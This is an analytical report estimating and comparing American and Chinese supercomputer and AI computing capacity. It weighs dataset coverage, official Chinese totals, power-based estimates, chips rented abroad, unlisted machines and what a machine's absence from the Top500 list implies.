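The team ran automated searches that returned more than 20,000 web pages, then used a language model to pick out about 2,500 possible clusters. They added company announcements, Top500 entries and machines that AI developers had mentioned when describing their models. Two Chinese-speaking analysts searched for machines in China and Hong Kong. The paper doesn't describe their methods, because Chinese websites cited in earlier reports had lost their content or begun to serve malware. After removing likely duplicates, doubtful cases and machines that were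 still only planned, the team had 470 systems for comparing countries, some from before 2019.

In March 2025, the dataset's supercomputers had a combined 16-bit speed of 910 EF in the United States (about 75% of the total), 190 EF in China (about 15%) and 56 EF in the European Union. Companies owned about 80% of the total, up from less than 40% in 2019. El Capitan, the largest known public machine, had 22% of the speed of Colossus, the largest known private one, which belongs to Elon Musk's xAI.

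The American lead depends on the number format. It is 4.8 to 1 in 16-bit arithmetic but 7.7 to 1 in the paper's H100-equivalents, which total 850,000 for the United States and 110,000 for China. Pilz and colleagues calculated H100-equivalents by dividing each machine's speed in the fastest format its chips support by the H100's 8-bit speed. A chip with no 8-bit mode therefore counts for half as much as it would if both chips were compared in 16-bit arithmetic. China's 190 EF would equal about 190,000 H100s in a 16-bit comparison, well above the paper's 110,000, so most of the Chinese capacity must come from chips without a faster 8-bit mode or from entries that list only a 16-bit speed.

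Pilz and colleagues estimate that they found 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. They compared their counts with outside estimates of how many chips of each type existed by the start of 2025.

| Chip | Estimated production | In the dataset | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 2.5 to 4.5 million | 830,000 | 18 to 33% |
| Nvidia A100 | 1.5 to 3 million | 234,000 | 8 to 16% |
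| AMD MI300 | 400,000 | 72,000 | 18% |
| Google TPUs | More than 4 million | 95,000 | Under 3% |
| Nvidia H20 (for China) | 1 million | None | 0% |
| Nvidia H800 and A800 (for China) | More than 200,000 | 2,000 | Under 1% |

They did the same for companies, using public claims about how many of Nvidia's H100-generation chips each one had.

| Company | Claimed chips | In the dataset | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
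| Meta | 350,000 | 149,000 | 43% |
| CoreWeave | 175,000 | 57,000 | 33% |
| Microsoft | 475,000 to 855,000 | 118,000 | 14 to 25% |
| Google | 170,000 | 8,000 | 5% |
| Amazon | 200,000 | None | 0% |
| Apple | 180,000 | None | 0% |
| ByteDance | 310,000 | 8,000 | 3% |
| Tencent | 230,000 | None | 0% |

The coverage figures in both tables come from dividing the counts. The paper's own figures differ slightly in two cases, with 20 to 37% for the H100 and 23% for CoreWeave.

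Coverage is better for companies that benefit from publicity. Nvidia and AMD sell to many customers and like to advertise large installations, whereas Google keeps most of its TPUs for its own data centres and has little reason to describe them. The company figures are also rough, and some are based on Nvidia's revenue, so they are not independent of the sales method.

Combined coverage is 17 to 21% for the six American companies and only 1.5% for the two Chinese ones. These figures can't be applied to whole countries, which would imply that China has more computing power than the United States, because the comparison includes only machines whose chip type is known, and many Chinese entries list only a speed. Pilz and colleagues therefore used a different check for China, the yearly national totals from the market research firm IDC.

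| End of year | Dataset (EF, 16-bit) | IDC total (EF, 16-bit) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10.5 | 75 | 14% |
| 2021 | 18.8 | 155 | 12% |
| 2022 | 34.6 | 260 | 13% |
| 2023 | 41.8 | 417 | 10% |
| 2024 | 146 | 725 | 20% |

The last two rows show how much a change in coverage can distort a trend. Chinese capacity in the dataset grew 3.5-fold in 2024, but IDC's total grew 1.7-fold, so half of the apparent growth came from the dataset including more of the existing capacity. Pilz and colleagues have similar doubts about an earlier swing, when China's share of the dataset rose from about 20% in 2019 to 40% at the start of 2022 and then fell back.

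They conclude that they cover China about as well as the United States. That is plausible but unproven, because they found no totals like IDC's for any other country. The Federal Reserve (2026) is more cautious and treats Epoch's data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound.

This method counts El Capitan, which Livermore publicises, but would miss classified clusters that nobody has announced, such as the NSA's.

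### How unequal coverage changes the ratio

A ratio from an incomplete dataset is right only if the dataset covers both countries equally well. Otherwise

true ratio = observed ratio × (Chinese coverage ÷ American coverage).

Suppose a dataset contains 500 units of computing power in the United States and 100 in China, a ratio of 5 to 1. If it covers 10% of American capacity and 20% of Chinese capacity, the real totals are 5,000 and 500, and the true ratio is 10 to 1. If the coverage is reversed, the totals are 2,500 and 1,000, and the ratio is 2.5 to 1. Both cases fit the 10 to 20% coverage range that Pilz and colleagues give, so their dataset alone can't show whether the United States has 10 times China's capacity or 2.5 times.

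IDC's figures help narrow this down by putting Chinese coverage at 20% at the end of 2024, the top of the range. If American coverage was between 10 and 20%, the true ratio was between 5 to 1 and 10 to 1. A ratio of 2.5 to 1 would require IDC to have missed half of China's computing power, and smuggling is unlikely to account for that much. Epoch's central estimate of smuggled compute for 2024 is 159,000 H100-equivalents, or about 160 EF in 16-bit arithmetic. Even if IDC missed all of it, Chinese coverage would fall only to about 17%, and the true ratio would be between 4 and 8 to 1. The customs data, at 72% to 10%, also give a ratio in that range.

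When coverage is this low, a single machine can also shift the comparison between countries. Colossus, at 200 EF in 16-bit arithmetic, was slightly faster than all the Chinese machines in the dataset combined. Without it, the American lead in 16-bit speed would have been 3.7 to 1 instead of 4.8 to 1.

### Official and market-research totals

China publishes a national figure for "intelligent computing", its term for computing that serves AI. It was 2,592 EF at the end of September 2026, two and a half times the level a year earlier, according to Interfax's *Китай намерен вчетверо увеличить общую производительность ИИ-систем к 2030 году*. The figure came from Liu Wenqiang, vice president of a Chinese research centre for the information industry. Several government bodies have issued such figures.

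| Date | Intelligent computing (EF) | Body |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | Industry ministry |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | National Data Administration |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | Industry ministry |
| July 2026 | Over 2,450 | Planning commission |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | Industry research centre |

*China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top* (People's Daily Online) and *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) give the two ministry figures. *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (Global Times, 2026) gives the end-of-year figure, and *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (ServerNews) gives the July figure.

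None of these reports gives the number format used for its figures, so 2,592 EF could be the capacity of about 2.6 million H100s in 16-bit arithmetic or only 1.3 million in 8-bit.

The official figures are most likely in 16-bit. IDC's total, which Pilz and colleagues treat as 16-bit, was 725 EF at the end of 2024, close to the ministry's 788 EF six months later. Estimates based on chip sales also suggest 16-bit. In 16-bit arithmetic, the official 1,590 EF at the end of 2025 would equal about 1.6 million H100s, which is between Epoch's estimates for China without smuggled chips (1.2 million) and with them (nearly 1.9 million). In 8-bit, it would equal 800,000 H100s, fewer than China had acquired legally. In 32-bit, which AI chips do at half speed or slower, it would equal at least 3.2 million, more than Epoch's total even with the highest estimate of smuggling.

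It is less clear what the officials count. Totals this large must be theoretical peaks, since nobody has tested all of the country's chips. The figure also grew unevenly, by at least 265 EF in July 2026 and then by at most 142 EF over the next two months, probably because the planning commission and the industry bodies count slightly different things.

Interfax also quotes the head of the National Data Administration as putting China's total computing power at more than 3,100 EF. Subtracting AI computing would leave about 500 EF, some 26 times the combined speed of the Top500. That remainder must include ordinary servers, and probably speeds in formats shorter than FP64, so it isn't evidence for or against hidden supercomputers.

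The same report mentions 52 sites with more than 10,000 AI chips each. If each site had exactly 10,000 Huawei 910C chips, each performing about 0.8 × 10^15 16-bit operations a second, the sites would total about 420 EF, a sixth of the national figure. Either many of the sites are far larger than the minimum, or most of China's AI capacity is in smaller sites.

Some of China's capacity is idle. ServerNews reports that data centres stand unused under a national programme to move computing to the west, where land and power are cheap, and that operators struggle to sell their capacity. Nobody has published a reliable national rate of use. The National Data Administration says that its national platform can schedule 110 EF, or 7% of the end-of-2025 total, but that is only the part the state can assign through one system, and private companies may be using the rest heavily. Chips also sit idle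 outside China, since about a fifth of those sold worldwide by the end of 2025 were probably not yet running.

IDC produces its figures with Inspur, which has a commercial interest in them because it sells servers. Their latest report forecast 2,576.5 EF for 2026, according to Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*, and the official figure passed that level by September. Officials also have a reason to count generously, because the industry ministry has set a target of 9,800 EF for 2030.

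A national total doesn't help find a classified cluster. A civilian ministry may leave military machines out of its total, and if it includes them, a single number doesn't distinguish them from the rest.

### Power and satellite images

Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and a large data centre needs cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. An analyst who knows how much power a site can use can estimate how many chips it holds. Pilz and colleagues use this formula for the opposite calculation, from chips to power:

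power = chip power × number of chips × 2.03 × building overhead.

The chip power is the maximum that the manufacturer specifies, 700 watts for an H100. The factor of 2.03 allows for the other parts of the system, such as general-purpose processors, network switches and storage. The building overhead covers cooling and losses in power conversion, and was about 1.10 for AI data centres in 2025. For Colossus in March 2025, with 200,000 chips, the result is

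700 watts × 200,000 × 2.03 × 1.10 = 313 megawatts.

The paper's headline figure of 300 megawatts for Colossus is the same estimate rounded, so the match does not test the formula. A better test is the 15% of machines whose owners reported their power use, for which the reported and estimated figures had a correlation of 0.97. But a high correlation was likely because the machines range from very small to very large, and the estimate for a single machine could still be well off.

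The formula can also be used to estimate the number of chips from a site's power. Each H100 accounts for 700 × 2.03 × 1.10 = 1,563 watts, so a site with a full capacity of 300 megawatts could run about 192,000 of them. Average draw is typically 60 to 80% of capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Data centers*, so if an electricity bill showed an average of 300 megawatts, the site could hold 240,000 to 320,000 chips.

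Not knowing the chip type can cause a similar error. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts for its computers, excluding building overhead, and a capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 2,100 watts per H100-equivalent, compared with 1,421 watts for an actual H100 and its share of the system. An analyst who saw only the buildings and assumed Nvidia chips would have estimated 120,000 H100-equivalents, nearly 50% too many.

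Epoch's estimate for Horinger combined images with other evidence. The researchers used a model to estimate power from the visible cooling equipment, then looked for signs that each building was running. In March 2026 they left out one building because its cooling towers gave off no water vapour and a crane still stood overhead. By May the images showed coloured streaks from moving fans and cars parked in front, and the researchers raised their estimate of the site's power from 42 to 87 megawatts. The images could not show what was inside, so the researchers relied on company statements and the availability of Huawei's chips, and adjusted for the district's reported server rack occupancy of about 76%.

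By September 2026 the site-by-site data covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. That is far more than the 10 to 20% that Pilz and colleagues covered, but the method favours large new campuses. Small clusters and chips in older shared buildings are hard to see or to separate from ordinary computing. Missing them may matter more in China if much of its capacity is at smaller sites.

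Of the four methods, this one has the best chance of detecting a large classified cluster. A machine that could outscore LineShine with Nvidia's B200 chips would need around 130 megawatts, and its cooling would be hard to hide unless the owner put it underground or inside a larger complex. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that its researchers find sites through news reports, announcements, databases and earlier work as well as images, so they could miss a site that nobody has mentioned. If they found it, they would know its approximate size but not necessarily its owner or purpose. If an agency rented part of a commercial campus, the chips it used would count as the cloud company's.

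### Chips that China rents abroad

Chinese companies also rent AI chips in other countries, mainly in the Malaysian state of Johor. Customs records and satellite images show these chips in Malaysia, and sales data list them under the data centre's owner. The chips should count towards the computing power Chinese companies can use, but not towards the computing power inside China.

In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated China's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips rented abroad, which its analysts thought made up more than a third. That leaves at most about 1.9 million inside China, close to Epoch's figure for the end of 2025 with smuggled chips included. The two estimates are not fully independent because both draw on CNAS's work on smuggling.

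By November, ChinaTalk's analysts had a new model that no longer agreed with the official figure. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips supply about a fifth of China's computing power, and that the rented clusters suitable for training advanced models total roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Together these figures imply a total of about 6 million, with 4.8 million inside China. In 16-bit arithmetic, the official 2,592 EF equals only 2.6 million H100-equivalents. The official count may miss many private or smuggled chips, or the model's estimate may be too high. ChinaTalk calls its numbers illustrative.

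The computing power that Chinese companies rent may soon be easier to measure. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. Existing providers must obtain licences within 90 days or face future export restrictions. If a provider refuses to identify its customers, the Commerce Department can treat it as a potential violator. If the department enforces the rule, it will have records of who rents these chips and where, though it doesn't have to publish them. The rule does not currently cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could rent chips in Virginia without appearing in those records.

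## How much do the missing machines change the comparison?

In November 2021, China's two unlisted exascale machines, OceanLight and Tianhe-3, would have ranked first and second on the Top500 and given China about half of the list's combined speed. In November 2026, they would have raised China's share from 12% to a little over 20%, still well below the United States' share. They hardly change the comparison for AI, because companies have bought far more computing power than any government laboratory has.

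The simulation totals use FP64 speeds on the HPL benchmark. OceanLight probably scores 1.05 to 1.2 EF and Tianhe-3 0.95 to 1.3 EF, so together they add 2.0 to 2.5 EF.

### Simulation in 2021

The 500 machines on the November 2021 list had a combined speed of 3.04 EF, according to TOP500. The national totals have to be estimated from the individual entries. TOP500's *Still waiting for Exascale* counts 173 Chinese machines and 150 American ones. The first 100 places on TOP500's list add up to 2.092 EF, of which two Chinese machines supplied 0.154 and 34 American machines 0.722. The other 400 shared the remaining 0.948 EF, an average of 2.37 petaflops each. If the remaining Chinese and American machines had that average speed, the totals were

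China: 0.154 EF + 171 × 2.37 petaflops = 0.56 EF

United States: 0.722 EF + 116 × 2.37 petaflops = 1.00 EF.

Every machine needed at least 1.65 petaflops to qualify for the ranking, which limits how far off the totals can be. China's total is between 0.44 and 0.72 exaflops, and the American total is between 0.91 and 1.20 exaflops.

Published totals for the two previous editions roughly agree with this. TOP500 (2020) gave the United States 0.669 EF and China 0.564 EF in November 2020, and insideHPC's *Fugaku Stays on Top of Top500 Supercomputer List* (2021) gave them 0.857 EF and 0.445 EF the following June. The June figure for China looks too low. It is 119 petaflops below the November figure, but China had lost a net 26 machines, which would have had to average 4.6 petaflops each to account for the drop. Machines normally fall off the bottom of the list, where performance was then below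 1.65 petaflops.

The table shows each country's total in FP64, with its share of the world total in brackets.

| Edition | Country | As published | Two machines added, low | Two machines added, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | China | 0.56 EF (18%) | 2.56 EF (51%) | 3.06 EF (55%) |
| November 2021 | United States | 1.00 EF (33%) | 1.00 EF (20%) | 1.00 EF (18%) |
| November 2026 | China | 2.36 EF (12%) | 4.36 EF (20%) | 4.86 EF (22%) |
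| November 2026 | United States | 7.40 EF (38%) | 7.40 EF (34%) | 7.40 EF (34%) |

On the published 2021 list, the United States came first, with Japan and China close together behind it. Adding the two missing machines puts China first, with at least two and a half times the American total. China would still come first without Tianhe-3, the less well documented of the two, because OceanLight alone, at its low estimate, gives China 1.61 EF, more than the highest possible American total.

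Each of the two machines would have been more than twice as fast as Japan's Fugaku, the official leader at 0.442 EF, and Fugaku would have dropped to third. People in the field knew this, and a co-founder of the list called the absence of China's new machines a major gap in the rankings, according to Chik.

At least one official report missed it, however. *Trends in High-Performance Computing* (2022), by the National Science Board, which oversees America's National Science Foundation, used the November 2021 list to assess China. It concluded that China's dominance was largely limited to less advanced machines doing routine work, such as running web and office applications, and that China had made little progress in the top 100. The board counted machines. Adding the missing ones would raise China's entries in the top 100 only from two to four, but would raise its share of the top 100's total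 speed from 7% to more than half. The board may well have been right about the 171 listed Chinese machines outside the top 100, but it was wrong about the top end. Its report says the list was consulted on 30 November, when TOP500's own summary already mentioned reports of several Chinese systems at exaflop level.

### Simulation in 2026

The same two machines matter much less now because the list's total has grown more than sixfold since November 2021. A missing exaflop would have added 33% to the total then, but would add only 5% to the November 2026 total of 19.57 EF. OceanLight alone would still have added more than the 0.83 EF that the whole list gained between June and November 2026.

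China already ranks second by combined speed on the published list, although Qazinform puts it seventh by number of machines. LineShine supplies 93% of China's combined speed. With OceanLight and Tianhe-3 included, the top three countries stay in the same order (the United States, China, Japan), but the ratio of American to Chinese speed falls from 3.1 to between 1.5 and 1.7.

Adding the missing machines would not change the top three. OceanLight would rank fourth or fifth. Tianhe-3 would rank fourth, just behind Frontier, if it runs at 1.3 exaflops, but seventh, below Germany's JUPITER Booster, if it runs at 0.95.

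To overtake the United States in FP64, China would need 5.04 EF of unlisted machines, about twice the combined high estimates for OceanLight and Tianhe-3. Among the other candidates, CNIS, which probably uses Hygon chips, might score up to 0.97 EF. The anonymous leader of China's 2024 domestic ranking scored 0.49 EF, three smaller anonymous machines on that ranking scored 0.42 EF combined, and ORISE might reach 0.10 EF. Adding all of these to the two high estimates gives 4.48 EF and a Chinese total of 6.84 EF, still slightly below the American 7.40 EF. Even this total may be too high, because it may count some machines twice.

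Jack Dongarra has described at least three Chinese machines of 1.3 to 1.7 EF and a fourth of 2 EF. These figures look more like theoretical peaks than HPL scores, though they would put China ahead if they were HPL scores. At a typical efficiency of 75%, the four machines would score between 4.4 and 5.3 EF, about what China would need to match the United States. China could therefore lead in this kind of computing in 2026, but only if the most favourable interpretation is right for nearly every Chinese machine and the United States has no unlisted capacity.

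### How much could the United States be hiding?

No public source gives the size of any unlisted American machine, so we can only estimate limits, and one of these is money. El Capitan cost about $600 million. The Next Platform estimated in 2021 that Frontier, which draws a similar amount of power, would use about $90 million of electricity and cooling in three years, so running El Capitan for five years might add $150 million. The total would be about $750 million for a machine with 1.81 EF of computing power.

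The US government publishes little about its intelligence budget beyond the total, which has recently been roughly $100 billion a year. If the agencies kept each machine for five years and bought only copies of El Capitan, they could afford the following:

| Share of budget | Spending over five years | Machines like El Capitan | HPL speed (EF, FP64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.5 billion | 0.7 | 1.2 |
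| 1% | $5 billion | 6.7 | 12 |
| 5% | $25 billion | 33 | 60 |

At 0.1%, the hidden American capacity would roughly offset the two Chinese machines, returning America's share of the world total to 38%. At 1%, the United States would have 58% of the total and China 13%. The plausible corrections therefore vary much more for the United States than for China, and nobody outside the US government can narrow the American range much.

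The largest row is a better guide to spending than to computing power. The intelligence budget also pays for satellites, aircraft and tens of thousands of salaries. The part spent on computing buys a lot of storage and ordinary office equipment, as well as code-breaking hardware that couldn't run HPL.

The price is also uncertain. A second El Capitan might cost less than the first because the developers have already designed it, but a secret one might cost more because it needs a secure building and cleared staff. Renting costs more. The Next Platform calculated that an exaflop on Microsoft's cloud would cost about $2.5 billion for three years at 2021 list prices, or about $2.4 billion without electricity. At that price, 1% of the budget would have rented only 1.2 exaflops.

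Nor is the budget a true ceiling, because the Defense Department can pay for classified computing out of other funds.

The NSA's deal with HPE averages $200 million a year, about 0.2% of a $100 billion budget, which suggests a value near the bottom of the table. If the NSA spent all of that money on machines like El Capitan, it could support 2.4 EF, slightly more than LineShine. The real figure is probably well below this, because much of the money is spent on handling data.

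Electricity use doesn't tighten the limit much. Excluding cooling, machines totalling 12 EF at El Capitan's efficiency would draw about 200 megawatts, which would be conspicuous at one site. Spread over seven sites, they would draw about 30 megawatts per site, less than many commercial data centres use.

Meta has publicly claimed 350,000 H100-generation chips, the largest block of American FP64 capacity missing from the list. If they could match the 39 teraflops per chip of Microsoft's Eagle, they would provide 13.7 EF, or 70% of the combined performance of the November 2026 list. Meta bought the chips for AI and would have to run them as several separate clusters. Still, the published totals for simulation depend as much on which companies submit their machines as on what governments hide.

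### The same sums for AI

OceanLight's fastest reported run reached 4.4 EF in a mixture of 32-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, equivalent to about 4,400 H100s. According to ITPro, the 96 largest known AI data centres in Epoch AI's November 2026 data had a combined capacity of 15.8 million H100-equivalents. OceanLight's run was equivalent to 0.03% of that capacity.

Even this overstates OceanLight's share, since those sites are only part of the world's stock. If their share is about 44%, as Epoch estimated for its sites in September, the world has around 36 million H100-equivalents. H100-equivalents measure theoretical capacity, so OceanLight's share should be based on its 16-bit peak of 5.9 EF rather than the lower speed it reached on one program. Tianhe-3's 16-bit speed is less clear, and the table's figure is based on the assumption that its chips speed up as much in 16-bit as OceanLight's do.

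| Machine or project | 16-bit peak (EF) | H100-equivalents | Share of 36 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OceanLight | 5.9 | 5,900 | 0.02% |
| Tianhe-3 | About 6 | 6,000 | 0.02% |
| CNIS | 21 | 21,000 | 0.06% |
| El Capitan (listed) | About 44 | 44,000 | 0.12% |
| Amazon's planned US government capacity | About 830 | 830,000 | 2.3% |

If OceanLight were listed, its share of the Top500's total FP64 performance would be more than 300 times its share of the world's AI capacity. The three unlisted Chinese machines together provide about 33,000 H100-equivalents, less than the publicly listed El Capitan.

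The missing machines make little difference within China either. The three machines would be 1.3% of the official Chinese total of 2,592 EF, if that figure is in 16-bit arithmetic and already includes them. Smuggled chips add much more uncertainty to a comparison of the two countries' AI capacity. Epoch estimates that they amount to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, and the gap between those figures is about 40 times the three machines' combined capacity.

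The largest visible candidate for secret American AI capacity is Amazon's plan to add 1.3 gigawatts for government customers. An H100 needs about 1,563 watts once the rest of the system and the building are included, so the plan could support

1.3 billion watts ÷ 1,563 watts = about 830,000 H100s.

Assuming the same chip, that figure is almost certainly too high for this project's classified AI capacity, because some of the power will go to unclassified regions, storage and ordinary servers, and Amazon may not build the full project.

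Newer chips could raise the number again. A B200 uses about 2 kilowatts with cooling and does more than twice the work of an H100, so the same 1.3 gigawatts could provide at least 1.3 million H100-equivalents. The estimate also covers only one of several suppliers and leaves out the agencies' own machines.

Even so, the whole project is modest by commercial standards. At H100 efficiency, Amazon's entire government expansion would be 830,000 H100-equivalents, while SpaceX's Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene average 1.06 million, based on ITPro's figures. The world's stock will also have grown by the time the expansion is finished. If the stock grew 2.6-fold in one more year, as it did in the past one, the expansion would be 0.9% of it.

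### Does a small share matter?

One could argue that a country's share of the world's computing power is the wrong measure for a government. A laboratory that simulates nuclear weapons needs one machine big enough for the job, and chips owned by a company like Meta don't help it. The whole simulation has to fit in the machine's memory, and its parts exchange data at every step, so scattered computers can't easily take over the work. TOP500, as quoted by ITPro, describes the recent growth as a shift "from capability systems to capacity systems", meaning from machines built for one enormous problem to machines that handle many smaller ones. A country could lead in capability systems while having only a tiny share of capacity systems.

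This argument is a good reason to take OceanLight seriously and to use the FP64 table for weapons work. But there is rarely a sharp threshold at which a machine becomes "big enough". Halving the spacing of a three-dimensional grid gives eight times as many cells, and in many programs it also halves the time step, so the work grows 16-fold. OceanLight is about 12 times as fast as TaihuLight on HPL, so in the same running time it could make such a grid only about 1.9 times as fine in each direction. The finer grid may be valuable to a weapons designer, but it doesn't determine whether a warhead can be simulated at all.

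Code-breaking by trying every key fits the argument less well, because total capacity matters more than the size of any one machine. Each extra bit in the key doubles the work. At 10^18 keys a second, searching for an 80-bit key takes at most two weeks. At a tenth of that speed it takes up to 20 weeks, by which time the message may no longer be useful. A 128-bit key would take far too long at either speed, so extra capacity changes the outcome only for a fairly narrow range of key lengths. Some public-key codes can be broken by factoring large numbers, which does require a tightly connected machine, because one stage of the best-known method solves a huge system of equations.

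Small shares of the world's capacity can also be useful for AI. Venado, the Los Alamos machine that runs OpenAI's models on a classified network, has 2,560 chips with AI accelerators. That is less than 0.01% of the world's capacity, but it is enough to run existing models on secret data. Training a leading model from scratch takes much more. OceanLight, Tianhe-3 and CNIS together have about a sixth of the capacity that xAI's Colossus had in March 2025, and commercial clusters have grown a great deal since.

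A government might not need its own machines if it can take over commercial ones. The US Defense Production Act lets the president put defence orders ahead of a company's other customers, and a 2010 Chinese law lets the authorities requisition civilian resources during a defence mobilisation. The Next Platform has argued for years that Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Facebook, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent could each divide its data centres into machines that would push every other system off the Top500. If so, the public rankings understate both governments' emergency capacity, and secret machines are a small part of that capacity.

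Even with legal authority, a government couldn't immediately use a commercial data centre for weapons work. An agency would have to move other customers off the machines, isolate the machines from outside networks and bring in cleared staff before it loaded any secret data. Even Venado, which a national laboratory already owned, had to change networks first. Chinese law also gives Beijing no power to seize the chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia and elsewhere, which provide a good part of those companies' AI capacity.

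Software takes longer to move than people or data. Physicists have spent decades writing simulation programs for particular kinds of processor, and The Next Platform considered it debatable whether all of them could be adapted to machines that rely on graphics chips. AI agents can now rewrite large programs much faster than engineers could in 2021, but a weapons laboratory still has to check the new version's answers against old results before trusting them. Even LineShine's chief designer, Lu Yutong, said in November that the Shenzhen centre still had to strengthen its domestic software, according to Global Times' *China's LineShine retains top supercomputer ranking in the world* (2026).

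The supply of suitable chips favours the United States. ByteDance and Tencent reportedly had 540,000 of Nvidia's H100-generation chips between them. If those were the H800 and H20 versions that Nvidia made for China, each has an FP64 peak of only about 1 teraflop, and seizing them all would give Beijing about 0.5 EF for simulation, half of what OceanLight already provides. Seizing Meta's 350,000 full-strength chips would give Washington more than 25 times as much. That advantage may disappear as American companies replace their H100s with chips like the B300, which are more powerful for AI but have little FP64 hardware and are therefore much less useful for simulating a warhead.

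## What may an analyst infer from a machine's absence?

A machine's absence from the Top500 is strong evidence only if its owner would probably have submitted it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much this matters. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a country has an unseen flagship, meaning a machine fast enough for the top ten. A new list comes out without one. If p is the starting probability and s is the share of flagships that owners submit, the new probability is

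p(1 − s) ÷ [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)].

An analyst may start with a 50% probability that a flagship supercomputer exists, then find that it is not on the list. If owners submit nine flagships in ten, the probability falls to 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or 9%, and the analyst has good reason to think that no such machine exists. If they submit one in twenty, it falls only to 0.475 ÷ 0.975, or 49%, and the analyst has learned almost nothing from the list.

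A machine's absence from a public ranking can lower the probability that it exists or leave that probability roughly unchanged, but it can never raise it, because a machine that doesn't exist is always absent. Anyone who believes a secret machine exists needs other evidence. Ten editions without the machine don't count as ten separate pieces of evidence, because an owner who decides once to stay off the list keeps the machine out of all of them.

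The submission rate is hard to choose. Outsiders know of five Chinese machines from recent years that are probably fast enough for today's top ten: OceanLight, Tianhe-3, CNIS, the anonymous leader of China's 2024 ranking, and LineShine. Only LineShine is listed. If an analyst starts with even odds that a machine exists and assumes a submission rate of one in five, the machine's absence lowers the probability only to 44%. The real rate is probably lower than one in five, since nobody can count machines that left no trace. In mid-2021 an analyst relying on China's earlier record might reasonably have assumed a rate of 90% and concluded that China probably had no exascale machine, although OceanLight had been running since March.

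Some owners list their machines more often than others. The US Energy Department has listed all three of its known exascale machines, so the absence of a fourth from the rankings is good evidence that its laboratories don't have one in full operation. The same reasoning fails for the NSA, which has no recent record of submitting anything under its own name. Even willing owners take time to list a new machine. LineShine came online at the end of 2025, according to Lockwood, and missed that year's lists.

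A listed machine, by contrast, sets a minimum. China has at least the 2.36 EF in FP64 that its listed machines reached, and the United States at least 7.40 EF, but either could have more. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation said in Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) that LineShine "would not crack the top five" if the big cloud companies submitted their systems. His claim is plausible for clusters of H100s. The 200,000 chips in xAI's Colossus would score about 7.8 EF if each matched the FP64 speed of a chip in Microsoft's Eagle and they could run the test as one machine. His claim is much less plausible for clusters of newer AI chips with little FP64 hardware.

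### Selection in what owners disclose

Owners do not disclose a random sample of their machines. LineShine was reportedly safer to submit because it had no government funding and no foreign parts.

The first claim rests on one remark to Dongarra, which Clark (2026) relayed in *China Takes Supercomputer Crown From U.S. for First Time Since 2017*. The Next Web's *China takes the supercomputer crown without US chips* repeats the claim, and World Trade Scanner's *China's LineShine Supercomputer Overtakes U.S. Rival, Signalling New Phase in Technology Race* reprints Clark's text, but an analyst should count the remark only once.

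The second is true only in a narrow sense. LineShine's processor uses an instruction set licensed from Arm, a British company. LineShine's HPL run relied on two open-source packages, OpenMPI and OpenBLAS, and Lockwood thinks its network uses an open interface that the US Energy Department helped start. The chip's manufacturer is still undisclosed, although one research firm called the processor Huawei's, according to ITPro's *A Chinese supercomputer just secured first place on the Top500 list* (2026).

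If these features helped LineShine get onto the list, the machines still hidden are more likely to have state funding, foreign-derived chips or both. CNIS, whose accelerators probably descend from AMD designs, fits that description. LineShine is therefore a poor guide to how the hidden machines work, and it would be wrong to conclude from it that China has given up on accelerators. Its appearance justifies raising the assumed submission rate only for similar machines. If officials still forbid centrally funded laboratories to submit, the 49% case continues to apply to those laboratories.

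An owner can also keep quiet about a machine that runs badly, so the publicly disclosed Chinese machines are probably more successful than the average Chinese project.

### China's lead by number of machines, 2017 to 2019

In November 2017 China had 202 machines on the list and the United States had 145. By June 2018 the count was 206 to 124, according to TOP500. That November it was 227 to 109, and Computer Weekly's *China leapfrogs US in supercomputer deployments* reported that China had more than twice as many supercomputers as the United States.

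Jones (2018) had already explained what was wrong with these counts in *Distortions, Trends and Quirks in the June 2018 TOP500 List*, finding that 124 of the 500 entries were identical copies of other entries. A manufacturer would run the HPL benchmark on one system, then submit an entry for every copy it had sold. Without the duplicates, Lenovo fell from 117 machines to 61, while its American rival HPE fell only from 79 to 62. Another 283 entries didn't name an owner, and Jones attributed about 238 of those to cloud, web-hosting and similar companies.

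Gilad Shainer, a marketing executive at the network manufacturer Mellanox, sorted the machines in the June 2018 ranking by the work they normally did. Only 253 were doing traditional scientific or engineering computing, according to The Next Platform. Of those, the United States had 85, Japan 35 and China 29. Counting only these machines removed 86% of China's entries and 31% of America's.

Shainer was not neutral, because Mellanox dominated the market for InfiniBand, the fast network used in many scientific machines, and removing clusters with ordinary Ethernet made InfiniBand look more popular. But individual entries support the general finding. One TOP500 record describes a Lenovo system at an unnamed "Internet Company", with a modest 10-gigabit Ethernet network. The system reached 49% of its theoretical peak, ranked 383rd in June 2018 and never appeared on the list again. The record for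 a Sugon cluster at "Internet Company (I)" is very similar.

The simple count reflected large server purchases by Chinese internet companies and the rise of Chinese manufacturers as major suppliers. It did not accurately measure scientific or military computing. It didn't even compare the two countries' internet companies fairly, because the American ones had little interest in submitting their systems. The Next Platform estimated that Google alone had about 3 million servers. In June 2018, the United States retook the lead in combined speed while its count fell to a record low.

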